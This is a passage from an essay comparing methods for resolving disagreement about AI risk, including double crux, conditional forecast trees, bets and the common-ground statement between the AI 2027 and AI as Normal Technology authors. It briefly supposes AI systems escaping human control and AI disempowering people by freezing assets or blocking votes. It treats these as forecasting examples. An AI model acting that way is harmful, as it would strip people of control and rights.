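In CFAR's example, A is the claim that pupils aged about 11 to 14 should wear school uniforms, and B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The two people define their terms, list their cruxes separately so that neither copies the other, and compare lists. When they find a shared crux, each imagines learning the answer and checks for any lingering reluctance to change their mind. Then they repeat the process on B, until they reach something they can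 look up or test. CFAR counts finding B as progress even if nobody can settle it, because the two now agree that their views on A depend on B.

Finding B could still leave Ruth and Tom no closer to agreement, though. Suppose they agree that AI systems escaping human control would mean a 40% chance of catastrophe, and that there is no risk otherwise. Ruth must then give escape a 50% chance and Tom 0.25%. Their whole disagreement is now about escape instead of catastrophe, which is useful only if escape is easier to investigate.

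Perfect cruxes are also rare. CFAR admits that finding them is the weakest part of its method, and that someone may have eight partial cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their mind. The method needs good faith, since people in an argument usually have a reason to hide what their belief depends on. To an angry opponent, a request to talk about underlying reasons can sound like a trap. And if the crux is how far to trust long arguments, as it often was in 2023, no experiment before 2030 will settle it.

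The evidence that double crux works comes mostly from workshop experience. CFAR asked readers to send in anecdotes, and Sabien marked the version in CFAR's handbook, *Double Crux*, "preliminary/tentative". On AI, the 2023 search for cruxes was the most thorough, and even its best question was expected to narrow the gap only slightly.

### Restating the other side's case

People can argue about cruxes only after they understand the other view. The simplest way to check is to state that view and ask its holders whether they accept the statement. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which judges who hold a view try to tell its real supporters from an opponent pretending to be one. CFAR has a gentler variant for three people, in which whoever is saying least tries to work out how the other two are talking past each other and offers a translation.

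Summaries of the normal-technology view often fail this test. One example is the title of an interview that the political scientist Yascha Mounk published in 2026, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. Narayanan's doubt is about speed. In the interview he said that AI was a transformative technology, perhaps on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, and added, "We're not AI skeptics."

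The worried side has the same problem. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic wrote that one of *AI 2027*'s authors had conceded that AI propaganda was less effective than feared. The author replied that he had been talking about a different scenario he wrote in 2021.

Restating the other side's view takes an hour or so and can remove disagreements that rest on misunderstanding, but it rarely resolves real ones. The participants in 2023 could state most of each other's arguments by the end and still disagreed. Restating can even make a disagreement look worse, if someone finds that the other side's view is as strange as they feared. But people who skip this step may spend weeks testing a crux that nobody on the other side holds.

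### Trees of conditional forecasts

A conditional tree links an outcome that nobody can check for decades to events that people can check sooner. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built such trees in *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 AI and existential risk specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this estimate, often one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they gave a new estimate assuming it had happened.

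Staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with exact criteria. One was about what the team called an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030. An event would qualify if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or stopped 5% of its voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each question was, and the researchers compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would fail to respond effectively. Its answer would resolve only 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty,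 compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

A tree also makes people commit in advance to how they would update whether or not the event happens, so they can't decide afterwards that its absence meant nothing. Suppose Tom gives the warning shot a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and would raise his estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it did. To be consistent, he must lower his estimate to about 0.05% if it doesn't. If Ruth gives the event a 10% chance and would raise her estimate from 20% to 40%, she should lower it to about 18% if the event doesn't happen.

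The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work. The sample was lopsided, since 13 of the 21 specialists put extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, while the superforecasters were all fairly sceptical. McCaslin and colleagues therefore couldn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry about AI. The superforecasters seemed to learn less than the specialists from questions about whether anyone had aligned AI with human aims, and more from questions about concrete harm, but with only eight superforecasters this is weak evidence at best.

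More fundamentally, people who disagree may not divide the future into the same events. *All Forecasting is Conditional Forecasting* suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities, as Tom did with Carlsmith's six premises. That works if the breakdown makes sense to you, but Tom might think Ruth's tree leaves out the events that matter.

The team has opened some of these questions to public forecasting on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Most of the evidence on whether people update as they promised won't be available until 2030 or later.

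### Bets

If one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 2%, a contract that pays $100 if it happens is worth $20 to the first and $2 to the second. At a price of $10, the buyer expects to gain $10 and the seller $8. Both expect to gain at any price between $2 and $20.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two people who both expected AI to develop more gradually than the most dramatic forecasts predicted. Remmelt thought he had about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus (not the critic Gary Marcus) thought Remmelt's chance was about 4%. Marcus would pay $25,000 in a crash, so any stake from Remmelt between $1,000 and $6,250 would have looked good to both. Under the bet, a crash required two of three signs, one of which was annual revenue at Anthropic below $400 million in 2025 or 2026. By September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more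 than 100 times that.

An accepted bet shows an outsider only whether each person's probability is above or below the break-even point. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for AI, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage breaks even only if he is 91% sure of winning, while Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below 91%. The two warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* at one stage gave Brundage a 17% chance.

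Brundage can miss two of the ten tasks and still win, and two of them are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. Zvi wrote in late November 2026 that AIs remain remarkably bad at writing. If that is still true in a year, Brundage will need all eight of the other tasks, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries. Converting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check looked very hard in 2024, but the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis now makes it look like one of his safer tasks.

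In 2022, Matthew Barnett and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by the end of 2025. Barnett conceded about a year later. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he gave two reasons. His timelines had been too long, and he had chosen the milestones carelessly, without noticing that existing trends would reach them unless progress slowed a lot. The bet helped to change his mind, but he lost it partly because of how he had set its terms.

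In a bet on catastrophe, the sceptic has to pay first, because the worried person couldn't collect after winning. The worried person repays a larger sum if the world still exists. Caplan describes one such bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan's later offer of the same terms to Greg Colbourn, with $250 paid upfront and $500 to be repaid.

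This bet is a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't repay if the world ends, so its value depends on interest rates as well as the probability of that happening. Doubling his money in 13 years would give Caplan a return of 5.5% a year, which he might have hoped for from shares. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% above inflation on savings, the bet was worth taking as long as he thought the world had more than about a 35% chance of ending by 2030, assuming the money was as useful to him before then as afterwards.

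Over longer periods, interest outweighs the effect of the disagreement. Suppose Tom lends Ruth $100 now, to be repaid in 2070 if there has been no catastrophe, and both could earn 2% a year elsewhere. Tom needs at least $239 back. Ruth would agree to repay up to $299, since she thinks there is a 20% chance she will never have to. Their odds of catastrophe differ 250-fold, but Tom's minimum interest rate is 2% a year and Ruth's maximum is 2.5%. That gap matters less than the uncertainty about whether either of them will be alive to settle the loan.

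Short-term bets with large stakes are more informative. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a sceptic who puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million describes giving 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe the sceptic 20,000 euros plus inflation. The interest is about 20% a year, so the bet makes sense for Colbourn only if he puts the chance of extinction by then close to 50% or thinks money for the campaign is worth a great deal now. Colbourn explained in the comments that a small sum would not have had the same impact, and said he had offered to go up to $250,000, selling a rental house if necessary.

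Bets also need a judge. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes terms under which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan himself judges that AI has dramatically changed the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044.

### What two opposing teams agreed on

To bet, people need a claim they disagree about and can check soon. In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen (one of *AI 2027*'s authors) and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at Anthropic, looked for strong near-term disagreements at a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

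Carlini then brought the two author teams together and wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared that November. By "strong AGI" the teams meant AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed on these forecasts:

- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. When it automates one part of a job or of AI research, the remaining parts will hold progress back.
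- If people built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.
- AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

They also agreed on policy. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Developers should be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and governments need their own experts. Using AI across the economy is generally good. A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

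| Where they still parted | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI will arrive | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2035 (Eli Lifland) and 2033 (Larsen) | Not soon; people will outdo the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What limits progress | Mainly AI's own ability, until it automates AI research | The need to learn from the real world, and slow adoption |
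| What benchmark scores mean | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | Little about whether AI can do the job |
| What happens if alignment stays unsolved | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Other controls will help to manage the effects |

The joint statement serves the goal of shared policy better than any other method here, since people who expect superintelligence and people who expect AI to resemble electricity both signed it. Whether someone forecasts transformative AI in five years or fifty hardly matters to a decision about protecting whistleblowers. But some of the agreement was easy to reach because the teams endorsed audits without saying who should have the power to stop a release, a question they might have disagreed on.

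The two teams said less about what would change their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. Both conditions would be met very late. The *AI 2027* team looks at earlier signs. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers, ahead of AI companies' revenue and the length of task that AI can complete. A reader of the article asked each side which observation in the next two or three years would change its view most. The teams had promised to work together on measures that could distinguish between the two futures they predict.

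One forecast the teams shared was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing on each. People chose the problems, and mathematics may not be what the teams meant by science, but the forecast still looks poor. Two sides can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they are extrapolating from the same few years.

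The *AI 2027* team has also scored its own scenario. In February 2026 it estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, according to a reader on the team's AI Futures Project blog. A critic on Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while revenue had reached 80%. The team later gave the most weight to uplift, the sign that was furthest behind.

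Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, which can inflate scores, but an agent may also fail a task only because a website asked it to prove it was human. The team set up a group of 17 researchers with differing expectations of AI to try it on long, messy tasks. In the group's first test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. It made two errors, one of which a person had to fix.

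Agents did worse at AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The researchers who wrote the two papers marked the results as they would a conference submission and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In both runs, the agent did all the engineering without help, but it abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, never tried a fundamentally different approach and left more than half of the money unspent. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers.

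Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal seems to contradict this, since Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than human experts only two months later. But Opus 5.5 is a newer model, and the tasks differ. TasteVal scores experiments on a set problem, while Kirgis and colleagues also needed the agent to see that its whole approach had failed. Each side can cite a result that supports its view, which is a good reason to exchange likelihood ratios. Suppose someone thinks the agents had a 60% chance of failing both papers if AI will automate AI research by 2028, and a 95% chance if it won't. The agents' failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, which would lower that person's probability of automation by 2028 from 50% to 39%. Success on at least one paper would have had a ratio of 8 and raised it to 89%.

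Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They recruited co-authors with other priors and reported that these co-authors disagreed with them about why the AI agents failed. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team next time.

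### Adversarial collaboration with AI's help

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered adversarial collaboration because he was tired of scholars talking past one another. In the process that *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes, the parties identify where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence together, and publish whatever they find. Few people do it. Both sides have to want it, and *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments won't end a dispute that has lasted a decade.

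Language models may reduce the work involved. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, examined a dispute among psychologists about how people estimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether they overestimate it even more when the group is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted and organised each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted some experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered them. People did overestimate the share, and by more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

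That is real convergence, but Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial collaboration without AI, so nobody knows how much the models added. The subject also helped a great deal, because the researchers could vary the faces and the communities and get an answer once people had looked at the displays. No experiment can vary whether a civilisation builds superintelligence. Smaller parts of the AI dispute, such as whether agents can do open-ended research, are easier to test. Kirgis and colleagues' design would suit a joint team working on that question if both sides chose the papers and wrote down their ratios first.

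For mostly theoretical disputes, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a template in which a neutral mediator keeps the dialogue constructive and settles disagreements over procedure. An AI system could take that role. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Uzogara, 2024) summarises work in which Tessler and colleagues trained a language model to write statements for small British groups discussing divisive subjects such as Brexit and immigration. More people accepted the model's statements than accepted those written by human mediators, and the groups ended less divided. A shared policy needs a similar kind of text, one that people can endorse.

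Two AI systems can also debate a question in front of a person. Rahman et al. (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that such debates improved people's judgement of claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points of accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, and sceptics who were initially wrong gained about 5. However, the researchers could check those judgements against known answers, which is not possible for estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

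Another problem with using a model to mediate an argument about AI is that the company that trained it has a stake in the outcome. A sceptic may suspect the model of hype, and a worried expert may suspect it of playing down the danger. Carlini works for Anthropic, but both author teams let him write their first draft, which they could check line by line and change wherever it misrepresented them. Anyone using an AI mediator should insist on the same right.
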